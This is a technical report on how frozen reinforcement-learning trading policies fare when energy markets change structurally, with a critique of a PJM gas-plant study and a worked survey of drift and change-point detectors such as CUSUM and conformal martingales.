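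The American benchmark gas price averaged $6.38 per million British thermal units in 2022, its highest level since 2008, according to the federal energy regulator's *2022 State of the Markets* (FERC, 2023). Efficient gas plants need about seven million British thermal units to generate a megawatt-hour, so fuel alone would have cost around $45 per megawatt-hour. Gas and electricity prices vary across PJM, and a well-placed plant could beat these averages, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

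MARS-DA's profit, spread over all hours at full output, was about $69 per MWh in 2022 and $4.70 in the second period. Subtracting the profit from the average price gives an implied cost of about $12 in 2022. The average price was $34 in 2024 and $51 in 2025, so the implied cost in the second period was between $29 and $46. Actual fuel costs fell between the two periods, even though the implied cost rose.

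The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also estimates what a new combined-cycle gas plant, the efficient type, would earn from selling energy. Its estimate fell by 46% in 2023 (*2023 State of the Market Report for PJM*, 2024), then rose by 9% in 2024 (*Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*) and by 20% in 2025 (*2025 State of the Market Report for PJM*, 2026). That left the 2025 estimate about 29% below the 2022 one, a far smaller decline than in the simulation.

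Part of the difference could arise because the simulated plant cannot stop when prices are low. That would reduce profits most in a year of thin margins, but it cannot explain why the 2022 profits were so high. An error in the fuel costs could explain both and would affect every method's drawdown.

### A reward that peaks at two dollars

The controller's reward is not simply profit. With the constants that Chen and colleagues give, it is

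r = π/1,000 − (5/2) × (π/100)².

The first term grows in proportion to the hourly profit π, and the second grows with π². The reward's slope is 1/1,000 − π/2,000, which is zero at π = 2. The reward is therefore highest when the whole 100 MW plant earns $2 in an hour, and any profit above $4 scores lower than no profit.

MARS-DA earned an average of about $6,860 an hour in 2022. Under this formula, a profit of that size gets a reward of about −11,761, and an equal loss gets about −11,775. Training on these rewards would barely favor a gain over an equal loss, and would teach a controller to keep every result close to zero.

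The controller can only do this by changing how it splits the plant's output between the day-ahead and real-time markets. Monitoring Analytics found that real-time prices varied more than day-ahead prices in 2024, with standard deviations of $24.84 and $19.40 per MWh. Such a reward would therefore usually favour the day-ahead market, which would reduce the plant's exposure to real-time price swings. The plant would still earn less if electricity prices fell relative to gas prices, because it has to sell 100 MW whatever the split.

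The 2022 results fit this explanation fairly well. MARS-DA had the lowest profit and the highest Sharpe ratio. It ranked fourth of five on the Sortino ratio, which is similar but counts only downside variation. Its high Sharpe ratio therefore seems to have come partly from giving up unusually good hours.

The second period fits less well, because MARS-DA also earned the most then. It made about $3.50 more per MWh than RollingOpt, while average day-ahead and real-time prices in 2024 differed by only $0.09. In a year like 2024, always selling day-ahead would have made profits steadier but hardly have raised them that much. MARS-DA may have timed its sales well, the two prices may have differed more in 2025 or at the plant's location, or the methods may have incurred different start-up costs and penalties.

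The constants may also be a misprint. Chen and colleagues say the squared term should discourage "jackpot-seeking" and favour steady gains, but a reward that peaks at $2 an hour would discourage nearly all gains. Swapping the two scaling constants, 1,000 and 100, would move the peak to $2,000 an hour. Changing the 100 to 10,000 would move it to $20,000, and the reward would then fall only during extreme price spikes. The training code would show which values the researchers used.

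Unlike plain PPO, MARS-DA has both a controller with two specialists and a reward that penalizes large results. Even with sensible constants, the comparison cannot show which of these differences reduced the drawdown.

### Ablations from the wrong year

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what it contributes. All the ablations in this study use data from 2022, when even the worst learned policy had a drawdown below 7%, so they cannot show which part protected the plant in 2024–2025.

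| Version | Sharpe ratio, 2022 | Maximum drawdown, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MARS-DA | 0.978 | 2.84% |
| Fixed weights of one half each | 0.458 | 3.69% |
| Third, "neutral" specialist added | 0.601 | 4.04% |
| "Homogeneous" agents (the SAC baseline) | 0.424 | 3.15% |
| "Best single" agent (the CVaR-PPO baseline) | 0.697 | 3.99% |

The last two rows repeat results from the main comparison. SAC is a single agent trained with a different algorithm, so it does not show what happens when similar agents replace the two specialists. CVaR-PPO is not part of MARS-DA either. A direct test would run the safe agent alone and then the speculator alone.

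The fixed-weight version is a real ablation, and it suggests that the controller's changing weights helped in 2022. But when Chen and colleagues discuss it, they give MARS-DA a profit of $64.3 million, a Sharpe ratio of 0.920 and a drawdown of 0.90%, while their main results list $60.1 million, 0.978 and 2.84%. The figures may come from different runs. If so, the drawdown varied threefold between runs, more than it differs between the full system and the fixed-weight version in the table. The fixed-weight version's profit of $77.5 million also exceeds the $70.2 million in revenue that a plant would have earned at PJM's average price, before fuel costs.

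Chen and colleagues compare the controller to a "circuit breaker" that moves towards the safe agent when prices become volatile. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.075 between volatility and the speculator's weight in 2022, which means that a linear relationship with volatility accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in the weight. The controller may still have reacted strongly to a few extreme spikes, but the correlation does not establish this.

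### What changed in PJM

Chen and colleagues describe the second period as significantly more volatile than 2022, but prices across PJM as a whole were less volatile. The table combines data from the monitor's reports already mentioned, Bowring (2022), in *2021 State of the Market Report for PJM*, and Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The 2022 wind and solar share is an estimate worked back from the 2023 figures.

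| | 2021 (last training year) | 2022 (first test) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar, % of generation | 4.2 | about 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Natural gas, % of generation | 37.7 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 42.7 |
| Coal, % of generation | 22.2 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Average demand, GW | 87.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| Installed capacity at year end, GW | 186.6 | 183.4 | 179.7 | 184.2 |
| Average real-time price, $ per MWh | 39.78 | 80.14 | 33.74 | 50.73 |
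| Standard deviation of price, $ per MWh | 27.72 | 135.55 | 27.54 | 58.74 |

Prices in 2025 were more volatile than in any training year, so the second period was partly outside what the agents had trained on. But 2022 was further outside, with twice the average price of 2021 and nearly five times the standard deviation, and the learned policies had only small drawdowns that year. High margins probably protected them, since a plant that makes money in almost every hour has little drawdown even if it divides its sales badly.

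Wind and solar grew from 4.2% of PJM's generation in 2021 to 6.5% in 2025. Most of the increase was solar, which rose from 0.9% to 2.8%. Solar output is concentrated around midday, so its share in those hours was higher than its annual share. But PJM in 2025 was still far from the "renewable-dominated" markets for which Chen and colleagues recommend their system. In Germany, renewables supplied more than half of the electricity that year.

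Other changes were at least as large. Gas replaced a good deal of coal, much of it during the training years, when the gas share rose from 30.6% to 37.7%. Average demand in 2025 was higher than in any training year, and PJM set a new record for winter peak demand. Installed capacity was slightly lower than in 2021. PJM's reserves exceeded its required margin by 5.5 percentage points in June 2022, but by only 0.8 points in June 2025. Monitoring Analytics names data centres as the main reason for the tight supply.

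The monitor also attributes 58.5% of the $16.99 rise in the average price between 2024 and 2025 to fuel and related supplies, 15.5% to penalties for overloaded transmission lines and 4.9% to scarcity pricing. This method assigns each price to the costs of the plants that set it, so it would not show whether solar power had changed which plants set the price. Still, the breakdown gives little reason to think that renewables drove prices in the second period.

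A gas plant's profit depends mostly on the difference between electricity and fuel prices, which was exceptionally wide in 2022. Renewables may have contributed to the results by changing prices at particular hours, but fuel costs, demand and a possible error in the simulation are all more likely explanations for the collapse in profit. The study is therefore weak evidence that renewable growth causes catastrophic drawdowns.

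### Runs that would separate the causes

The easiest useful test would be to run the baselines on January 2023 to August 2024, which the study skipped. In 2023, the average price fell by 61%, while the share of wind and solar stayed almost the same as in 2022. If the baselines' profits also collapsed and their drawdowns passed 50% in 2023, growth in renewables could not be the reason.

Researchers could run each specialist alone in the second period, along with fixed rules that always sell 0%, 50% or 100% day-ahead. If the 100% rule also had a drawdown near 8%, neither the controller nor the speculator would be needed to explain MARS-DA's result. Researchers could also train a single PPO policy on the controller's reward to see how much of the protection came from the reward. They could let every method shut the plant down to see how much of the drawdown came from forced sales at a loss.

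None of these runs would show whether the old training data caused the drop. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the single policies on prices up to August 2024 and test them on the same second period. If the retrained policies' results also fell by more than half, the cause would be the market or the simulated plant, and newer data would not have helped.

Researchers would need a model of the whole market to isolate the effect of renewables, because recorded prices already reflect the solar farms. They could calculate prices for 2024–2025 with wind and solar held at their 2021 levels but with actual fuel costs and demand, then run the same frozen policies on both sets of prices. The difference in drawdown between the two runs would be the part due to renewables.

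## Failures and structural changes seen in operation

Showing that a structural change broke a deployed trading policy requires knowing what the policy was, when its owner last trained it, and what it earned before and after the change. Traders rarely publish any of this. Market monitors publish prices, offers and revenue for whole fleets of batteries, which combine learned policies, fixed rules and human traders. The energy record therefore documents the changes well but contains very little about how any one policy performed after them. Two better-documented cases of automated decisions losing money come from share trading and house buying.

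### Texas batteries after 2023

A battery in Texas can trade energy or sell reserves. When it sells reserves, the grid operator, ERCOT, pays it to keep capacity ready for sudden shortfalls and small corrections. Reserves used to be more profitable. But the state's battery capacity grew from about 300 MW in 2021 to 9,505 MW at the end of 2024, according to the independent market monitor's annual review, *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (Potomac Economics, 2025). In 2024, batteries supplied 84% of one reserve product and 77% of another. The average price of ECRS, a ten-minute reserve that ERCOT introduced in June 2023, fell from $76.77 per megawatt-hour in 2023 to $9.62 in 2024.

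Enverus' *ERCOT battery profits drop as market saturation reshapes Texas storage* (2025) reports average battery revenue of $149 per kilowatt in 2023 and projects $17 in 2025, a fall of 89%. Modo Energy, another commercial analyst, estimates that revenue through November 2025 was about a sixth of the 2023 figure.

More batteries were only one cause. When ERCOT introduced ECRS, it held the reserve capacity back from the energy market, which created artificial shortages. Potomac Economics estimates that these cost the market more than $12 billion in 2023 and less than $1 billion in 2024. A policy trained on 2023 prices would therefore have learned from prices that partly reflected an operating procedure whose effect was much smaller in 2024. Texas also had 61–85% fewer extremely hot days in 2025 than in any other recent year, although Modo Energy found that revenue was lower even at comparable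 temperatures.

Weather is a less likely explanation for low prices after the summer of 2026, when demand passed the records of 2023 yet prices stayed low and stable. In *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, Wamsted and Feaster (2026) attribute this to new solar and battery capacity.

No source traces any of this lost revenue to a particular learned policy, so what follows is inference. Suppose a policy trained on 2023 data learned always to sell ECRS, and that a megawatt used for energy trading instead would earn $25 an hour. Selling ECRS would earn about $52 an hour more than trading at the 2023 reserve price, but about $15 less at the 2024 price of $9.62. The policy's cumulative revenue would still keep rising in 2024, so it would show no drawdown, although the owner might be unable to repay the loan that bought the battery.

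A policy trained on 2023 data might also have learned to hold battery charge back for price spikes. If it waited for shortages, it would have held that charge unused for most of 2025. ERCOT adds a payment to energy prices when reserves run low. That payment was active for 1,458 hours in 2022 but only 57 hours in 2025, when it averaged $2.26 per MWh in the hours it applied (McDonald, 2026, *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*).

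The fleet as a whole changed its offers between 2023 and 2024, unlike a frozen policy. In 2023, batteries offered 42% of their energy at the highest price the market allows. In 2024, they offered 29% at that price, and the share offered at $0–100 rose from a quarter to nearly half. Potomac Economics also found that revenue per kilowatt from energy trading rose in 2024, even as total battery revenue fell. Fleet totals don't show whether owners retrained their software, overrode it, or added newer batteries with newer policies.

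The decline was milder in California, where average net market revenue fell from about $53 per kilowatt in 2024 to $45 in 2025, according to California ISO's *Department of Market Monitoring 2025 Special Report on Battery Storage posted*. Bonner (2026), in *'Set it and forget it'*, reports a claim by the company Gridmatic that California operators missed out on millions by using static bidding strategies. This is close to the failure this report examines, but Gridmatic has a commercial interest in the claim, the static strategies may not have been learned, and the claim is that operators earned less than they could have, not that they lost money.

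### Joint clearing of energy and reserves in Texas

On 5 December 2025, ERCOT changed its market rules. Previously, it assigned reserves in the day-ahead market and dispatched energy around those commitments in the real-time market. Now it runs a single calculation every five minutes to determine whether each megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). ERCOT also stopped modelling each battery as a generator and a separate controllable load, each with its own price curve.

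An older policy would produce the wrong kind of output for this market. That failure is easy to notice because the battery can't bid properly until the software is changed. Failures that leave the software running are harder to catch. For example, ERCOT uses a default "proxy" offer when a battery has submitted no reserve offer. Drake puts this default at just under $15 per megawatt for two reserve products, while Modo Energy's *ME BESS ERCOT December 2025* (2026) reports that real-time reserve prices stayed close to zero in the first month. An old system that submitted no real-time reserve offers would therefore probably have sold almost no real-time reserves, without any error message.

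The meaning of one input also changed. ERCOT's real-time demand figure included the electricity used to charge batteries until 5 December, when ERCOT removed it. By October 2025, the difference between the two definitions averaged 900 to 1,000 MW over the day, according to Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026). A frozen policy that used this figure would have received data showing a fall in demand that never happened, mostly in the hours when batteries charge, and might have acted as if prices would be lower. In the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues, this is a change in observation.

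Neither Drake nor Grid Status reports a trading loss from the changeover. Battery owners knew the date in advance and offered reserves at much higher prices that day, presumably to cover the risk of something going wrong, so some of the ECRS awards went to gas turbines. Day-ahead reserve prices changed little afterward, except that the price of one slower reserve rose from $2.20 to $3.80. An owner who had updated the bidding software and the demand input but not the policy would probably have lost little in that first month.

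### Quarter-hourly prices in Europe

Europe's joint day-ahead auction switched from hourly to 15-minute prices for delivery from 1 October 2025, according to SDAC (2025), which runs the auction. Each day now has 96 prices instead of 24.

Prices also began to follow a sawtooth pattern within the hour. On German mornings, the first quarter of each hour is often the most expensive because solar output is rising, and in the evening the order reverses. Montel's *The rhythm of electricity* describes this pattern as familiar from intraday trading. A developer could therefore have found examples in intraday records, but not in day-ahead records. Before the switch, Montel's forecasting service had no real quarter-hourly day-ahead prices to train on, according to Montel's *Clean energy package switch to quarter-hour trading in the day-ahead auction*.

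The effect on a trading policy is again an inference. The exchange EPEX SPOT also planned to publish an hourly index, the average of the four quarter-hour prices, so an hourly policy could keep using that. Suppose the prices in one evening hour are €80, €90, €100 and €110 per MWh. An hourly policy that spreads the sale of 1 MWh evenly over the hour receives the average, €95. A battery that can deliver 2 MW could sell the same energy in the last two quarter-hours for €105, so the hourly policy still makes the sale but earns €10 less.

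Feeding the new data into code that assumes one row per hour could do far more damage. Many forecasting programs find last week's price by counting back 168 rows. With four rows an hour, that reaches back only 42 hours, to a different time of day. The simple pumped-storage rule that Klicks and colleagues tested compares the current price with prices from the past 34 hours. If it counted rows, it would now cover only eight and a half hours, which on a summer afternoon might include only solar-hour prices and leave out the evening peak.

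Data can also disappear. SMARD's *15-minute wholesale prices available* reports that technical problems at first kept the new 15-minute prices off the German regulator's platform. In July 2026, an Indian power exchange renamed the fields that divide renewable bids by type, and one price forecaster lost part of its inputs even though the power plants and their customers had not changed, according to *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026).

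### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several funds that used statistical models to buy some American shares and bet against others lost heavily, while the market as a whole moved much less. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% of its value.

Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple trading rule of the same general type as the funds' strategies. Each day, the rule buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It has no fitted parameters, so outdated training can't explain its results. The table shows its daily return with $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales per dollar of capital, and with $4 of each.

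| Day in August 2007 | $1 bought, $1 sold short | $4 bought, $4 sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday night, the rule had lost about 7% with the smaller positions and 25% with the larger ones. A fund that held its positions until Friday would have cut those losses to about 1% and 7%. Leverage therefore made a bad week dangerous, and a fund that sold on Thursday, whether by its manager's choice or a lender's, missed the recovery and made its loss permanent.

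Khandani and Lo hypothesize that crowding caused the initial losses. In their account, at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds sold too. The quick rebound fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect.

Before the crash, the simulated rule's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to make up for shrinking profits. Texas battery operators crowded into reserves in a similar way. But when their reserve income falls, they do not have to quickly sell positions funded with borrowed money, which may be why crowding there led to a long decline in income instead of a crash.

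### Zillow's home-buying business

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. Its offers depended on a model's forecast of the resale price. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses, up from 3,805 the previous quarter, and sold 3,032. In November it announced it would close the business, wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

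House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, then more slowly that summer. Zillow told shareholders that it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. Of the cases here, this one has the most direct link between a forecasting model and a reported loss.

Factors other than the model also contributed to the loss. Zillow had paused purchases in October 2021 because it could not renovate houses fast enough, and a longer wait before resale leaves more time for prices to move away from the forecast. *Business Insider* reported that November that managers had also raised offers in order to buy more houses, under a plan called Project Ketchup. Zillow did not publish how much of the write-down came from the forecasts and how much from decisions to pay more.

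The effect of scale is easier to estimate. Zillow held about 9,790 houses at the end of September, so the write-down came to roughly $31,000 per house. At the end of June it had held about 3,140. The same write-down per house would then have come to just under $100 million, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the decision to expand. A limit on holdings would have prevented that part of the loss.

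Its larger rival Opendoor bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter and reported a gross profit of about $200 million, so the slowdown alone did not make losses inevitable. But Opendoor's methods did not protect it a year later, when it wrote down its houses by $573 million in a single quarter after mortgage rates had risen sharply.

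## Detecting that the environment has changed

Zillow already owned almost 10,000 houses when it told shareholders that it had paid too much for them. A detector is a program meant to warn of such problems sooner. It computes a score from a signal, such as the latest prices or the day's profit, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches changes earlier but causes more false alarms, so a short detection delay means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. The signal determines which changes a detector can catch.

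### Unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detectors fit a probability distribution to the training inputs and flag new inputs that are unlikely under it. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those inputs. For a new input x, the score is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this is the number of standard deviations between each input and its mean, squared and added up.

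A detector that links prices to hours can catch a change that a range check misses. In the battery example, the prices after solar growth (€55 at 3 a.m. and €10 at 1 p.m.) were familiar from other hours. If training prices over all hours average €45 with a standard deviation of €20, then €55 is 0.5 standard deviations from the mean and €10 is 1.75, so neither stands out. Now suppose the detector treats each day's two prices as a pair, with means of €30 at 3 a.m. and €60 at 1 p.m., standard deviations of €10 and no correlation. It scores a pair by measuring each price's distance from its mean in standard deviations, then adding the squares. The new pair scores 2.5² + 5² ≈ 31, while only about 5% of training days would score above 6 if prices were normally distributed.

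An autoencoder can handle many inputs at once. It is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It trains only on ordinary data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the score. But Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well too.

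Detectors of this kind don't catch changes in what follows a familiar input. If the price at 3 a.m. is still €30, nothing in that hour's input shows that afternoon prices will now be low.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several models to predict the next state, each on a different random sample of the training data. Their predictions should be similar where the data was plentiful and differ where it was sparse, so the variance of the predictions serves as the score.

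Suppose five models predict at 3 a.m. that the 1 p.m. price will be €58, €59, €60, €61 and €62. The variance is 2. If the price turns out to be €10, the variance is still 2, because it is calculated only from the predictions. All five models learned from the market before solar power grew, so they make the same mistake. Low disagreement shows that the models had similar training data for this input, which is no evidence that their prediction is right.

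### Errors of a learned transition model

Comparing the prediction with the outcome would catch that mistake. In a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), several networks each use the current state and action to predict a probability distribution for the next state. The detector draws samples from all the distributions, and its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest sample. If the nearest sample is €60 and the actual price is €10, the score is 2,500.

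A large error can also mean that the next state was always hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct for this by adding a second model that works backwards from the next state to the previous one, and comparing the probabilities from the two models. The second model brought no benefit. Without it, the detector raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner and was at least about as accurate, so the researchers recommend using only the forward model. Two simpler steps did help: comparing each score with the usual score at the same point in an episode, and averaging the last 20 scores.

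But averaging over different situations can hide a change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells, and its model predicts that 75% of moves succeed. A wind then raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves both ways equally often, 75% of its moves still succeed, so a monitor of the overall rate would miss the wind. A monitor that also used the direction of each move could catch it.

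When price forecasts become too low at night and too high at midday, the errors cancel over the day, so the average error can hide the change. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) keep a running average of only the largest errors, regardless of sign. A change confined to certain conditions is then less likely to be lost among ordinary results. They tested the method on artificial data and British electricity prices.

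A model that predicts only states also misses changes in the reward. A new grid fee would reduce the battery's profit without changing the price or the stored energy. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward in their simulations, the transition detectors' scores stayed exactly the same, while a change-point test that used the reward detected the change.

### CUSUM, step by step

Change-point tests add up evidence over time, so they can catch a shift that is too small to stand out on any single day. The best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It can monitor prediction errors or profit. Suppose the battery's daily profit averages €24 before the change and −€46 after it, with a standard deviation of €50. The test then works as follows:

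1. Find the midpoint between the two averages, which is −€11.
2. Set the sum S to zero.
3. Each day, subtract the day's profit from −€11 and add the result to S.
4. If S is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. If S has reached the threshold, here €200, sound the alarm. Otherwise, return to step 3 the next day.

With xₜ as the profit on day t, steps 3 and 4 are

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − 11 − xₜ).

On an average day in the old market, step 3 adds −€35 to S, which stays near zero. Suppose the first six profits after the change are −€60, −€20, −€90, €10, −€70 and −€46. S is then €49, €58, €137, €116, €175 and €210, and the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

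If daily profits are normally distributed and independent, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about six days and a false alarm roughly every four years. Halving the threshold to €100 shortens the delay to about three and a half days but increases false alarms to about one every 80 days.

Without the reset in step 4, a good year in the old market would lower S to about −€12,800, and losses after the change would take another year to bring it back to zero. With the reset, and a threshold high enough to make false alarms rare, CUSUM has close to the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same average time between false alarms. Gary Lorden proved this in 1971, as *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) recounts. The basic test also requires the distributions before and after the change, and an owner rarely knows the second. If the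 battery's profit fell only to €12 a day, it would still be above the midpoint of −€11, and this version of the test would take about 260 days on average to raise an alarm.

### Why profit is a slow signal

The battery's change is easy to detect because average profit moves by €70 while daily variation is only €50. Most trading profits are much noisier. Suppose a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio moves from +1 to −1. After T years, its average return should lie 2√T standard errors below the old average. A one-sided test with 5% false alarms and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change) needs a difference of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so

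T = (2.487 / 2)² ≈ 1.55 years.

With an annual volatility of 20%, the strategy would have lost about 31% of its capital on average by then. Detecting a decline from +1 to zero would take 6.2 years.

These figures assume normal, independent returns with constant, known volatility, and a single test that uses only data from after the change. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list the assumption of independent normal returns among five common errors in work with Sharpe ratios. If good and bad days tend to come in runs, the test needs more data.

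*Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) documents a real decline of this kind. It tracks a fast trend-following strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue, from 1950 to 2025. The strategy's Sharpe ratio over five-year windows used to range from 1 to 2.5, but after 2010 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cumulative profit was flat from 2009, but the strategy may have started to weaken around 2000, so even with hindsight the start of the decline is uncertain by almost a decade.

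Prediction errors can reveal a change much sooner. In the battery example, the 1 p.m. price is five standard deviations from its old average on the first day, while average profit has moved by only 1.4. But a forecast error may cost nothing, so an alarm based on errors can detect a real market change that doesn't matter to the policy.

### Baselines that move with the market

Many detectors compare new data with recent data, partly to avoid an alarm at every change of season. Because a slow trend also shifts this recent baseline, these detectors can miss it. Suppose the midday price falls by €50 over five years, or 2.7 cents a day. The average of the past 90 days lags the trend by about 45 days, so today's price is typically only €1.25 below that average. With daily variation of €10, this gap would not trigger an alarm.

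By the end, prices would be €50 away from a fixed baseline taken from the training years. But that baseline would also set off alarms when the seasons or fuel prices changed, unless the designer compared each July with earlier Julys and adjusted for the cost of gas.

### Betting tests and conformal martingales

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. A newer family of tests limits the probability of ever giving one. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and repeatedly places bets that would make no money on average if the old model were right. If it sounds an alarm when its capital reaches 20, the probability that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

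Kurečka and colleagues use such bets to check agents' transition models. In their line-of-cells example, the model allows any success rate from 65% to 85%. One possible bet on each move to the right multiplies the capital by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.995, so the bet has no expected profit under the model. With the wind, 95% of these moves succeed, and the capital typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves. The designer would not know about the wind in advance, so the monitor spreads its capital over many bets.

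A conformal test martingale works the same way but doesn't need a transition model. It ranks each new score, such as a forecast error, among earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If errors have grown, high ranks become more common, and betting on them increases the martingale's value.

In the classical version, each new score joins the comparison set, so data from after the change gradually make later data look ordinary. A fixed comparison set avoids this, but detection can still be slow. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the delay of one such test grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary observations, because the monitor had lost capital on bets before the change. Their own test, which holds back some capital for every possible starting date, detected late changes two to five times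 faster than earlier tests.

The false-alarm limit for conformal tests holds only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Hourly electricity data violate this, because one unusual hour tends to follow another. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5% on real forecasts, including electricity, traffic and weather forecasts. At most about 7 of the 135 runs on clean data should have set it off, but all 135 did.

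"Clean" meant only that Han and Qu had added no errors, so some of the alarms may reflect real changes. But when they ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data with no drift, the monitor went off in all 60 runs. On artificial exchangeable scores, it went off in at most one of 60. A power trader can't rely on the 5% without a similar check.

### Benchmark results

In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on frozen policies in six simulated environments, including a moon lander, walking robots and a video game. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of ordinary steps triggered an alarm. The table shows six of the detectors. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the steps after a change.

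| Detector | Signal | False-positive rate | Average delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Inputs | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder | Inputs | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| PEDM | Transition errors | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | Transition probabilities, forwards and backwards | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated changes in inputs | 50.5% | 182.5 |

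Transition models did best on both measures. The delays are less impressive than they look, because an alarm that went off at random in 5% of steps would take only about 20 steps on average to go off. A 5% false alarm rate would also be unworkable for a battery that trades hourly, since it means about 440 false alarms a year. CUSUM did poorly partly because of its method and partly because it monitored raw inputs such as positions and speeds, which change all the time in a moving robot.

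The comparison covered noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The first three changed only the recorded observations, so the results provide little evidence about lasting changes in how an environment works.

OOD-RL-Bench includes such changes, but only for one policy that lands a spacecraft. In one test, the lander's movements gradually became exaggerated over 200 steps. PEDM scored a step after the change higher than the matching ordinary step about 87% of the time, the best result among eight detectors. But its alarm took 326 steps on average, out of a possible 334. The researchers had set its threshold at the highest score seen in ordinary validation data, which kept false alarms rare but made the alarm too late to be of much use. A detector based on simple statistics of recent inputs took 81 steps.

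Scores also drift within an ordinary episode. In the ACTI study, 8 of the 15 detectors could distinguish late steps from early ones even when the environment had not changed. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after a change with the same step in an unchanged run. A test on electricity prices would need a similar control for season, because otherwise the arrival of winter could be flagged as a structural change.

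### FineFT and the limits of its agents

*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds a detector to a trading system for cryptocurrency futures. The detector is meant to stop the system from relying on its agents when the market no longer resembles their training data. The system trades with five times leverage, so a 10% price move against it costs about half of the capital behind the position.

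The researchers first train a group of deep Q-networks together. For each piece of market experience, the training algorithm mainly updates the network whose value estimate was already closest, along with its neighbours in a numbered list, so the networks specialize in different conditions. The researchers then divide the validation period into types of market, such as rising, falling and sideways, by the slope of the price, and keep the most profitable agent for each type.

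Next, they train one variational autoencoder (VAE) per market type on about 300 indicators calculated from recent prices and orders. A VAE compresses its input into a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for distributions far from a standard normal one. A low loss means the current market resembles the training data for that type.

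During trading, the system chooses a policy in four steps:

1. Calculate each VAE's loss on the recent market states.
2. Convert each loss to a percentile of the losses recorded for that market type, so that a high score means a familiar market.
3. Average the scores over a recent window, with more weight on the latest ones.
4. Use the agent for the market type with the highest score. If even that score is below a threshold, switch to a conservative policy.

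The conservative policy opens no new positions, and it closes an existing one only if that trade has fallen more than 5% from its peak.

Qin and colleagues trained the system on 2022 data, validated it on the first half of 2023 and tested it on the second half. For each market, the table compares the system with the highest-earning of 12 rival methods.

| Market | FineFT return | FineFT maximum drawdown | Top rival's return | Top rival's maximum drawdown |
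|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

FineFT had the smaller drawdown in every row, but it earned the most only in Bitcoin, although the paper's text states that it did so in two markets. The text also states that FineFT had the lowest risk in all four markets, but one rival had smaller drawdowns in Polkadot (4.7%) and Ether (6.1%). That rival lost about 5% in each, and its very low volatility suggests that it barely traded.

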